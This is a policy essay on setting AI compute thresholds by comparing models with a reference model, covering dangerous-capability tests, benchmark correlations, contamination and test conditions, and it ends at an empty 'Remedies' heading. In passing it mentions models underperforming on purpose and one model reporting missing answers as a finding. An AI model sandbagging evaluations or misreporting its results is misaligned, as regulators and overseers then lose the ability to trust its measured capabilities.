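Because the rule takes the minimum, one false positive can set the threshold too low. If a regulator tests 20 small models that all fall short, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Requiring a second, independent pass would cut that to about 5%. Conversely, the threshold will be too high if testers miss a capability in the smallest model that has it. Heim and Koessler point out that proving a model lacks a capability is hard, since small changes in a prompt can change the result a lot. A model might also underperform on purpose.

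The US executive order on AI of October 2023 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. This was a thousandth of the threshold for general models. The order did not derive the number from a reference model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and Koessler would judge any domain threshold by whether compute predicts risk in that domain and whether few enough developers would exceed it for a regulator to manage. They doubt that a threshold for specialised tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, would meet either condition. Data quality matters much more for these tools than for general models, and training them generally takes about 100 times less compute. At the earlier estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^23 costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could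 afford. Heim and Koessler think a threshold might make more sense for language models trained on biological sequences, although there is little research on how those models improve with compute either.

A specialised tool is also hard to compare with a general reference model. It may be unable to answer a written question or coach a novice, so the question sets and trials described above cannot show whether it gives the same help. Evaluators would probably have to compare it with another specialised tool.

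### Pass or fail

Many dangerous-capability evaluations produce a categorical judgment rather than a score. Anthropic, for example, uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

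Anthropic places Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, so a rule based on these levels would treat all four as equivalent. Anthropic's comments suggest more variation within that level. It found the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model that only just reaches CB-1 would get the same verdict. The verdict also doesn't show regulators when smaller models are getting close to a level, so the compute threshold would stay the same and then drop suddenly when one of those models reached it.

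Some results are more graded. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on two exercises, each with 16 participants. Graders estimated that the submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. The estimate for the newer model is about 1.8 times as high, but both figures are estimates of work that nobody did, and no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what number would have changed the verdict. A regulator would need that number to set a margin.

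Companies can change their levels. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the testing of Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic's February policy already put less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. A company may have good reasons for both changes, but a law that borrowed the company's levels would change whenever the company revised them.

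Testing also tends to focus on the strongest models. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help with known weapons, so its testing concentrates on whether a model can replace or speed up experts. That makes sense for a company deciding how to release its best model. A reference-model rule instead requires repeated tests of ever smaller models at a level that the leading models passed long ago. A regulator would probably have to pay for those tests.

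It would also have to keep some of them secret, because detailed questions about weapons could help the people the law is meant to stop. Unlike the secret questions in an ordinary benchmark, these might never be safe to publish, even after use. A court or an independent panel with security clearance could still review them.

### How well general scores predict dangerous ones

These difficulties would matter less if comparing models on a general score gave nearly the same result as comparing them on dangerous capability. METR mentions, without giving figures, that benchmark scores seem highly correlated across domains. Epoch AI's combined scores predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.85, but time horizons do not measure how much a model would help someone cause harm.

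For two of Anthropic's models, a general score would have been a good guide to dangerous capability. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, which it does not rank among its most capable models, did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many general tests, and it came close to or beat Mythos 5.1 in the four domains in the table above.

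A model can match the reference in general capability but be less capable of causing harm, as Opus 5 illustrates. Anthropic describes it as comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many tests, and ahead on some. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz judges it weaker at cyberattack and biology, partly because Anthropic avoided training it in those areas. If Mythos 5 were the reference, Opus 5 might count as a match on a general score. The threshold would then fall to the compute Opus 5 used, even though Opus 5 gives less help with the harms in question.

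The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 was especially large in cyber tests. According to R&D World, with safeguards off, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit for 70.8% of the targets in one test, and Opus 4.8 did so for 8.8%. Mythos Preview's odds of success were therefore about 25 times those of Opus 4.8. A general average would understate a difference like this because it includes fields where the two models are closer.

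A correlation across all models also overstates how useful general scores are for this purpose. The correlation is high because weak models do badly at almost everything and strong ones do well. A match rule compares models whose general scores are already close, and among those, a developer's choices about training in one domain matter much more.

Supporters of direct testing can argue that even a coarse test of dangerous ability is better than a precise general score, but this depends on how coarse the test is and how well the general score predicts dangerous ability. Suppose dangerous ability in one domain has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and ten times as much compute adds 10 points. If general scores predict this ability with an R² of 0.85, the typical error is about 3.9 points, or a factor of 2.4 in the compute threshold. Suppose also that a pass-or-fail test shows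 only that a model lies between two levels, and that it is equally likely to be anywhere between them. Guessing the midpoint gives a smaller typical error only if the levels are less than about 13 points apart, a 22-fold difference in compute. If they are further apart, the general score is the better guide to how close a model is to the reference.

This comparison treats the general score's error as random, which makes the score look better than it should. If developers avoid dangerous training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, or specialise in it, the general score will be wrong in the same direction every time, and adding more general questions won't help. A regulator can reduce the error in a direct test by recruiting more people or adding intermediate levels. It could use general scores to decide which small models to test and then set the number from the direct results, at least in domains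 where developers are known to train selectively.

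## How uneven capability moves the threshold

When a developer trains selectively, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, its model can match the reference model in one subject and trail it in another. A match rule has to reduce that mixed result to a yes or no. People disagree about how much this matters. If models that are good at one thing are usually good at everything, a single score describes them well enough, and the choice of rule makes little difference. But if developers choose what their models are good at, two models with the same total score can differ widely in the domain a law is meant to cover.

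### Any domain, all domains or an average

In an invented example, the reference model took 10^26 FLOP to train. Newer methods match it in mathematics at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, in coding at 2 × 10^25 and in laboratory biology at 8 × 10^25. A law could require a match in any one domain, in all of them, or on a weighted average:

```
any domain:         T = min(C_1, C_2, ..., C_n)
all domains:        T = max(C_1, C_2, ..., C_n)
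weighted average:   log T = w_1 × log C_1 + ... + w_n × log C_n
```

- T is the threshold, in FLOP.
- C_i is the training compute at which current methods reach the reference's score in domain i.
- w_i is the weight of domain i, and the weights add up to 1.

To calculate the average, we assume that scores in every domain rise 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, roughly the rate on Epoch AI's public index. A model trained with C FLOP then leads the reference by 10 × log10(C / C_i) points in domain i, where C_i is the compute needed to match the reference in that domain (a negative lead means the model trails). With equal weights, the average lead is zero when C is the cube root of the product of the three C_i values, about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

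| A match means | Threshold (FLOP) | Mathematics | Coding | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any domain | 2 × 10^24 | level | 10 points behind | 16 points behind |
| Equal-weight average | 1.5 × 10^25 | 8.7 ahead | 1.3 behind | 7.3 behind |
| All domains | 8 × 10^25 | 16 ahead | 6 ahead | level |

The last three columns compare a model trained exactly at the threshold with the reference. The "all" threshold is 40 times the "any" threshold, although both come from the same test results. The three developers in the first worked example planned runs of 6 × 10^24, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The "any" threshold covers all three, the average threshold covers two, and the "all" threshold covers none.

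The "any" rule could cover weak models. The smallest of those runs would produce a model 11 points behind the reference in biology, but its developer would still have legal duties because the model is good at mathematics. The "all" rule could miss strong models, such as the one from the largest run, which would comfortably beat the reference in mathematics and coding but fall 2 points short in biology. A margin of 3 points would cover this model by lowering the threshold to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could also deliberately avoid an "all" rule by neglecting one domain.

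An average can count a model as equivalent despite a large deficit in biology if it is strong enough in mathematics, and it can miss a model that equals the reference in biology but is poor at mathematics. The threshold also depends on the weights. Giving half the weight to biology and a quarter to each of the others raises it to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while giving half to mathematics lowers it to 9 × 10^24. A domain whose scores rise twice as fast with compute has the same effect as one with double weight, even if the law weights every domain equally. If the reference already has nearly full marks in mathematics, no candidate can score much higher there. The average then depends on coding and biology alone, and the threshold rises to 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

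The example assumes that one training recipe achieves all three results. If the recipe that needs the least compute to match the reference model differs by domain, 8 × 10^25 FLOP is only a lower limit for the "all" rule, because a single recipe that matches the model in every domain may need more.

Adding domains to the list can only lower the "any" threshold and raise the "all" threshold. Chance has the same effects. Suppose a candidate is exactly as capable as the reference in ten domains and, with no margin, each comparison is a coin toss. The candidate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching in all ten and is almost certain to match in at least one. Even with margins that give it a 95% chance of matching in each domain, it would match in all ten only about 60% of the time.

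A long list of domains also makes it likely that a better model will be worse in at least one of them. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had gained about 90 rating points over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on long business projects and had cut its hallucination rate from 92% to 51%. But GPT-6 Astra rated lower on presentation, where GPT-5.6 Sol still led all models. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the reference and presentation counted as a domain, GPT-6 Astra would not match it under an "all" rule.

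### Evidence for one general ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis grew out of this observation. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that the method separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. Researchers now apply it to AI models and benchmarks instead of people and mental tests. If a single factor explained all the variation between models, a candidate that matched the reference in one domain would match it in every domain, and the three rules would give the same threshold.

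In people, the largest factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). In AI models it usually explains more. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, plus two smaller factors that were also larger than chance would produce. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study of 591 models that found 66%. The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where the main component explains about half.

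The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Krakauer's five benchmarks are all text problems with easily checked answers, while Epoch AI's collection includes video, computer use and a factory-building game. An analysis can only find abilities that its tests cover. The *ADELE technical blog* makes this point about two 2023 studies, one that found three factors and another that found a single factor.

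Simpler comparisons also suggest a general ability. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the models identically. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and still 0.68 for tests of different kinds. Epoch AI's index also predicted scores on individual benchmarks fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 results and 0.71 for those with more than 25. However, the index was fitted to these same scores, so its predictions for a new model would probably be less accurate.

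Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so all these figures are higher than they would be for models of the same age. Krakauer tried to correct for this by removing each benchmark's average improvement over time. The main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high.

As with dangerous capability, general scores are less predictive among models that are already close in general capability. Suppose general capability varies across all models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and strengths and weaknesses specific to biology vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. General capability then explains 80% of the variance in biology capability. Among models whose general capability has a standard deviation of only 2 points, it explains 14%. The biology-specific variation is still 5 points, and at 10 points per tenfold increase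 in compute, a 5-point advantage is equivalent to using 3.2 times as much compute.

### Equal totals, different strengths

The index's errors vary with the developer and the type of task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than their capability numbers predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The paper treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic had focused on code and Google DeepMind on images.

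Epoch AI found the same pattern when it removed the general component from its data. Models scored higher on the next component, which was only borderline significant, if they were good at working through tasks on a computer, and lower if they were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. The five lowest were all OpenAI's.

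Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general component. A single deep ability may improve performance in every domain, or many separate abilities may improve together because customers want all of them and developers pay for each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters for a threshold because, if the abilities are separate, today's models are evenly capable for commercial reasons, and a developer could leave out a regulated domain. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities and gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training data.

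Laboratories also change what they emphasise between releases, so a regulator could not correct for a laboratory's emphasis with a fixed adjustment. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared coding and science scores for 34 models from ten laboratories and found a correlation of 0.72, which means each score accounts for about half the variation in the other. The slope of the relationship ranged from 1.15 at Google to 0.23 at DeepSeek, which had switched from favouring reasoning to favouring code.

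Epoch AI's comparison of September 2026 shows what this does to a match. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the general index. On separate indexes for each subject, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. With no margin, the verdicts would be:

| Rule | Reference is Fable 5.1: does GPT-6 Astra match? | Reference is GPT-6 Astra: does Fable 5.1 match? |
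|---|---|---|
| General index | yes | no |
| Any domain | yes | yes |
| All domains | no | no |

At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 3-point gap in software engineering corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute. The gap on the general index, which favors the other model, corresponds to a slightly smaller factor. With a margin of 3 points, the two models would match both in software engineering and on the general index, whichever was the reference.

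Tests outside the index can show larger gaps. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements but failed in different ways. GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs gave no answer, and then reported the missing answers as a finding. Fable 5.1 produced a graph too cluttered to read.

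By November both companies had released successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied on the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and that neither model met the staff standard. The two models would therefore match under a rule based on the index, but not under one based on these tasks unless it allowed a very wide margin. However, there are few tasks (11 in October), and they all come from one research organisation.

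*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order on a different set of 206 work tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. If each task is graded pass or fail, a lead of 2.9 points could easily be chance. Still, the three comparisons give a tie, a clear lead for Anthropic's model and a slight lead for OpenAI's, so a legislature that chose among them would partly be choosing which developer to regulate.

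### Narrow models

The most uneven case is a model that matches the reference model in a regulated domain and nowhere else. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human go players, could only play go.

Suppose a similarly narrow model matches the reference in laboratory biology after only 10^24 FLOP but trails it by 30 points in both mathematics and coding. Its equal-weight average is 20 points below the reference's, so it doesn't count as a match under an averaging rule or an "all" rule. It does count under an "any" rule, which lowers the threshold for everyone to 10^24 FLOP unless the regulator treats specialised models as a separate class. A regulator that did so would need a definition of "specialised" that a developer could not meet or avoid by adding some ordinary text to the training data.

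Restricting the list to regulated domains removes much of the disagreement between the three rules. In the first example, mathematics caused most of the 40-fold spread. Without it, and with coding as a proxy for cyberattack, "any" gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, "all" gives 8 × 10^25 and the average gives 4 × 10^25, a fourfold spread. If biology is the only regulated domain, all three rules give 8 × 10^25. When several domains remain and each can cause severe harm independently, "any" follows the purpose of the law most closely, because being bad at cyberattack does not make a model safer in biology. However, "any" also imposes duties on more developers, which is easier to justify for a duty to notify the government than for a ban on training.

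*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends replacing the single number with a profile of several abilities, and treats tests of dangerous capability as relevant to policy even when their results do not follow general averages. A profile would show a regulator where a candidate model falls short of the reference model, but the regulator would still need a rule for deciding from the profile whether the two match.

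General models may come to replace some narrow ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now say they use language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. But the biologists use language models to read the literature, write and code, so this does not show that general models match specialised tools at tasks like predicting protein shapes.

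### Are profiles becoming more even?

Krakauer's results suggest that they are becoming less even. On four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those of the following six months, and 64% among models released after that, when developers began to train models to reason at length. Krakauer also calculates an effective number of dimensions:

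```
d = (λ_1 + ... + λ_K)² / (λ_1² + ... + λ_K²)
```

Each λ is the amount of variation that one component explains, and K is the number of benchmarks. d ranges from 1, when one component explains all the variation, to K, when all components explain equal amounts. On five benchmarks, d rose from 1.19 in the earliest of those periods to 1.62 in the next.

This evidence is thin, because the 64% comes from four models and Krakauer describes the results as provisional. Saturation could also produce the decline, because when every model scores nearly full marks, the remaining differences are mostly noise and the tests stop agreeing. Amin offers a weak sign of stability, in that five models released after the analysis ended had coding and science scores within the range it predicted.

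A regulator could measure unevenness more directly by tracking the ratio of the largest C_i to the smallest, which is 40 in the worked example. If the ratio falls from year to year, profiles are becoming more even and the choice between "any" and "all" matters less. The regulator would need developers to disclose training compute, and would need enough models of different sizes to estimate each C_i.

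A regulator could measure unevenness with less work by using only domain scores. Epoch AI publishes indexes for mathematics and software engineering, and its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* also reports one for cybersecurity. For each new model, the regulator could subtract the reference's score in every domain and record the gap between the highest and lowest differences. Noise makes models look more uneven than they are. With a typical error of 2 points in each of three domains, a candidate equal to the reference in all of them would still show a gap of 3.4 points on average, equivalent to a 2.2-fold spread in compute. Repeating the tests would show how much of the gap is real.

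The tests would have to be hard enough to separate current models, and some should measure abilities that developers have not trained for. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual test correlate with the general component, although outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training. The Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, could serve as such a test. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects to a professional standard, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. A useful correlation would require results from many more models.

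Even good domain scores can miss unevenness within a domain. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) finds that the newest models still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors. Two models could have the same biology score but fail at different steps of the same experiment.

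## How distorted test scores move the threshold

The thresholds calculated so far assume that test scores accurately measure what a model can do. A score can be too high because the model was trained on the test questions or for that kind of test. It can be too low because testers gave the model too little time or poor tools, or because its developer wanted a low score.

### Which errors cancel out

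An error moves the threshold only if it affects the reference model and the candidates differently. If scores rise by k points for each tenfold increase in compute, the effect is:

```
measured threshold = true threshold × 10^( (e_R − e_C) / k )
```

- e_R is the error in the reference model's score, positive when the score is too high.
- e_C is the same error in the candidates' scores.

In this invented example, the true threshold is 10^25 FLOP, k is 10 and each error is 3 points.

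| Error | e_R | e_C | Measured threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10^25 |
| Inflated candidates | 0 | +3 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Inflated reference | +3 | 0 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Under-tested candidates | 0 | −3 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Under-tested reference | −3 | 0 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Both inflated equally | +3 | +3 | 10^25 |

Inflated candidate scores make it look as if matching the reference model takes less compute than it does, so the threshold falls too far and covers developers whose models are weaker than the reference. An inflated reference score keeps the threshold too high, and so does under-testing the candidates.

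Inflation cancels out if it raises the reference model's and the candidates' scores equally, but there is reason to expect more of it in the candidates' scores, because newer models can have seen test questions published after the reference model's training ended. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the related point that contamination makes apparent progress on a benchmark diverge from real progress. An inflated score for one small model can lower the threshold for everyone, as can a lucky pass on a dangerous-capability test.

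### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways it happens. Developers may scrape the test files from the web, or scrape blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Their fine-tuning data may contain questions modelled on a benchmark. Some developers add test questions on purpose to raise their models' scores.

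A developer can search its own training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and passages with similar meanings. Outsiders usually have only the model, but they can check whether it predicts the test text suspiciously well, or whether its score drops when they reword the questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. A regulator therefore cannot treat a clean result as proof that a model is uncontaminated.

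Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, ran an early test of how much contamination matters. They had people write 1,205 problems similar to those in GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics problems from 2021, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. If so, contamination helps weak models most, which is a problem for a rule that looks for the smallest model able to match the reference.

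Leading models have since shown clear signs of contamination on a harder test, the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI considered almost impossible, some because their hidden tests required details missing from the instructions. The evidence shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points each one gained from it.

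OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed broken ones that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lax tests explain some of these passes. For the rest, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

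*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage directly in four base models. The team gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it answered. A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote another complete question and its answer, neither of which was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. The team then recalculated average scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

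| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

If DeepSeek's model were the reference, ERNIE would match it with 7 points to spare on the original scores but fall 8 points short on the corrected ones. The correction may go too far, since a model might be able to solve a leaked problem without remembering it. The correction also misses any item that a model memorised but did not write out.

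The same team found signs of leakage in a finished model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On nine of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, it stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. Using Kimi K3 as the reference for K3.1 Pro would therefore mean comparing a fairly clean score with a more contaminated one.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) offers the best evidence that such errors usually cancel out. Xiao and Cheng compared scores on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, where leaked test questions produced an average advantage of 18.7 points on the original wording. When they ranked 47 public models on both versions, the rank correlation was 0.997 and no model moved more than three places.

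Those models come from older families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for models from late 2026. As with the correlations between domains, a high figure across all models is less reassuring for a match rule, because the rule compares models with similar scores. Xiao and Cheng estimate that contamination differs between models by 3.5 points at the 95th percentile and by 16.4 points at most. If ten times as much compute adds 20 points of accuracy, an error of 3.5 points changes the threshold by a factor of 1.5, and an error of 16.4 points by a factor of 6.6.

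### Training for the kind of task tested

A developer can raise a score without using any test questions, by training the model on similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and do not consider it cheating. They studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, comparing those trained before November 2023 with later ones. To compare them at equal compute, they fitted this equation:

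```
A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θ × N + r
```

- A is accuracy and C is pretraining compute.
- c_e is the level of log compute at which accuracy starts to rise above chance.
- α is the rate at which accuracy rises after that.
- N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones.
- θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and fitted the equation again. The practice data for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, contained about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the data for GSM8K contained about 600,000 mathematics examples.

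| Test | Newer models' lead (points) | Difference after equal preparation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |

Neither remaining difference was statistically significant. Fine-tuning only some of the older models created the lead artificially. Those models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than otherwise identical ones.

These results weaken any claim that a newer model matches an older one with less compute. Suppose again that ten times as much compute adds 20 points of accuracy. The 7.3-point lead on MMLU would then look like a 2.3-fold saving in compute, but the saving nearly disappears if the older model gets the same practice. Across all the models, equal preparation cut the apparent progress per unit of compute to about a sixth of its original size. After 64,000 practice examples, the compute that older models needed to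 beat random guessing on MMLU also fell, from 1.3 × 10^22 to 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

Whether a regulator should correct for this depends on what the law is meant to control. If anyone can provide practice for little money, the older model's low score understated its ability, and the reference score R should be higher. If few people can fine-tune the model, its ability on release is the better guide, and the newer model's advantage is real for its users. Regulators have more reason to count what models can do after fine-tuning if the law covers models that might be stolen or published.

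*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model separately for each benchmark. The average agreement between benchmark rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. The largest common factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Some of the unevenness that makes "any domain" and "all domains" rules disagree may therefore come from differences in how models were prepared for the tests.

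Equal preparation also raised the agreement between rankings by average loss and by average benchmark score from 0.55 to 0.84. Loss before fine-tuning predicted benchmark scores after fine-tuning well for base models, but much less well for models already trained to follow instructions.

None of those models had more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied mathematical reasoning, though also in small models. They compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with versions that developers had trained to reason. The reasoning versions led by an average of 27 points, but the gap almost vanished after all the models had the same short period of reinforcement learning. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, so familiarity with the task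 does not explain every gain. Leading laboratories now use far more reinforcement learning than this, and their gains might hold up better.

Training a model towards one test can make it worse on others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) took seven public models tuned for SWE-bench and tested them on four other coding benchmarks. Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in the other ten, although some of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

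### Running time, tools and prompts

The same model can get very different scores under different test conditions. On MMLU, testers can list the answers as lettered options or check which answer the model gives the highest probability of following the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that switching to the second format cut newer models' lead over older ones from about 7 points to 1, with no extra training. Limits on answer length can also affect scores. The default settings for GSM8K cut some models off after 256 tokens, before they had finished reasoning, so Zhang, Da and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000.

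For agent tasks, scores also depend on the software that lets a model read files and run commands. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group significantly upgraded this software in February 2026. A reference score from 2025 and a candidate score from later in 2026 would therefore come from different tests.

Models tested with the same software can still differ in effort. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve, runs every model with the same tool. Its June 2026 results, from *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, still show large differences in running time and cost. Some of the models have an effort setting, which controls how long they work.

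| Model and effort setting | Tasks solved | Average output (tokens) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 37% | 276,000 | $7.34 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 31% | 59,000 | $2.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 30% | 76,000 | $5.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 12% | 196,000 | $9.48 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 6 percentage points more tasks than Kimi K2.7 Code, but produced almost five times as much output and cost 2.6 times as much. These figures don't show which model would solve more tasks with equal resources.

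A regulator could give both models the same inference budget (the computation they may use while answering, measured in tokens), give them the same amount of money, or compare the best scores they can achieve. In an invented example, the candidate costs a quarter as much per token as the reference but needs more tokens to do well.

| Tokens per task | Reference score | Reference cost | Candidate score | Candidate cost |
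|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | $4 | 38% | $1 |
| 200,000 | 56% | $8 | 46% | $2 |
| 400,000 | 57% | $16 | 52% | $4 |
| 800,000 | 57% | $32 | 56% | $8 |

The candidate trails the reference model by 12 points when each gets 100,000 tokens, but leads by 2 when each gets $4. The candidate's best achievable score is 1 point below the reference model's, so it matches only if the rule allows a margin. The size of the budget matters as much as the type, since the candidate also trails by only 1 point when each model gets 800,000 tokens.

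A token limit is easy to enforce, but it penalises models that reason at length, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Comparing models at equal cost is closer to what users care about, but developers set the prices, so a price change could alter whether a model matches the reference. Comparing the best achievable scores suits a law about severe harm, because a determined attacker would choose the most effective setting. Testers can never be sure they have found the best score, so such a rule would need a generous spending limit, announced in advance.

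### Why a developer might want a low score

High scores attract customers, so developers usually want them. But under a model-by-model test, a low score can save a developer money, because a model that falls short of the reference is exempt from the legal duties. The developer gets the whole benefit, and the temptation to lower a score is greatest when the model is close to the reference.

A periodic test weakens this incentive because the regulator sets one threshold from evidence about many models. Hiding one model's ability has no effect if another equally efficient model shows the same ability. But if one model is much more efficient than the rest, hiding its ability raises the threshold for every developer. Suppose the most efficient model to match the reference took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the next took 2 × 10^25. If the first model's developer conceals the match, the threshold will be 2.5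 times as high as it should be, and every run between those two figures will escape the duties.

Some developers would benefit from a lower threshold. A large company that expects to be covered anyway might want its smaller rivals to have the same duties, so it could make one of its own small models look as capable as possible. Before relying on a developer's scores, a regulator should therefore ask what the developer stands to gain and compare those scores with the ones the developer advertises.

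### Remedies

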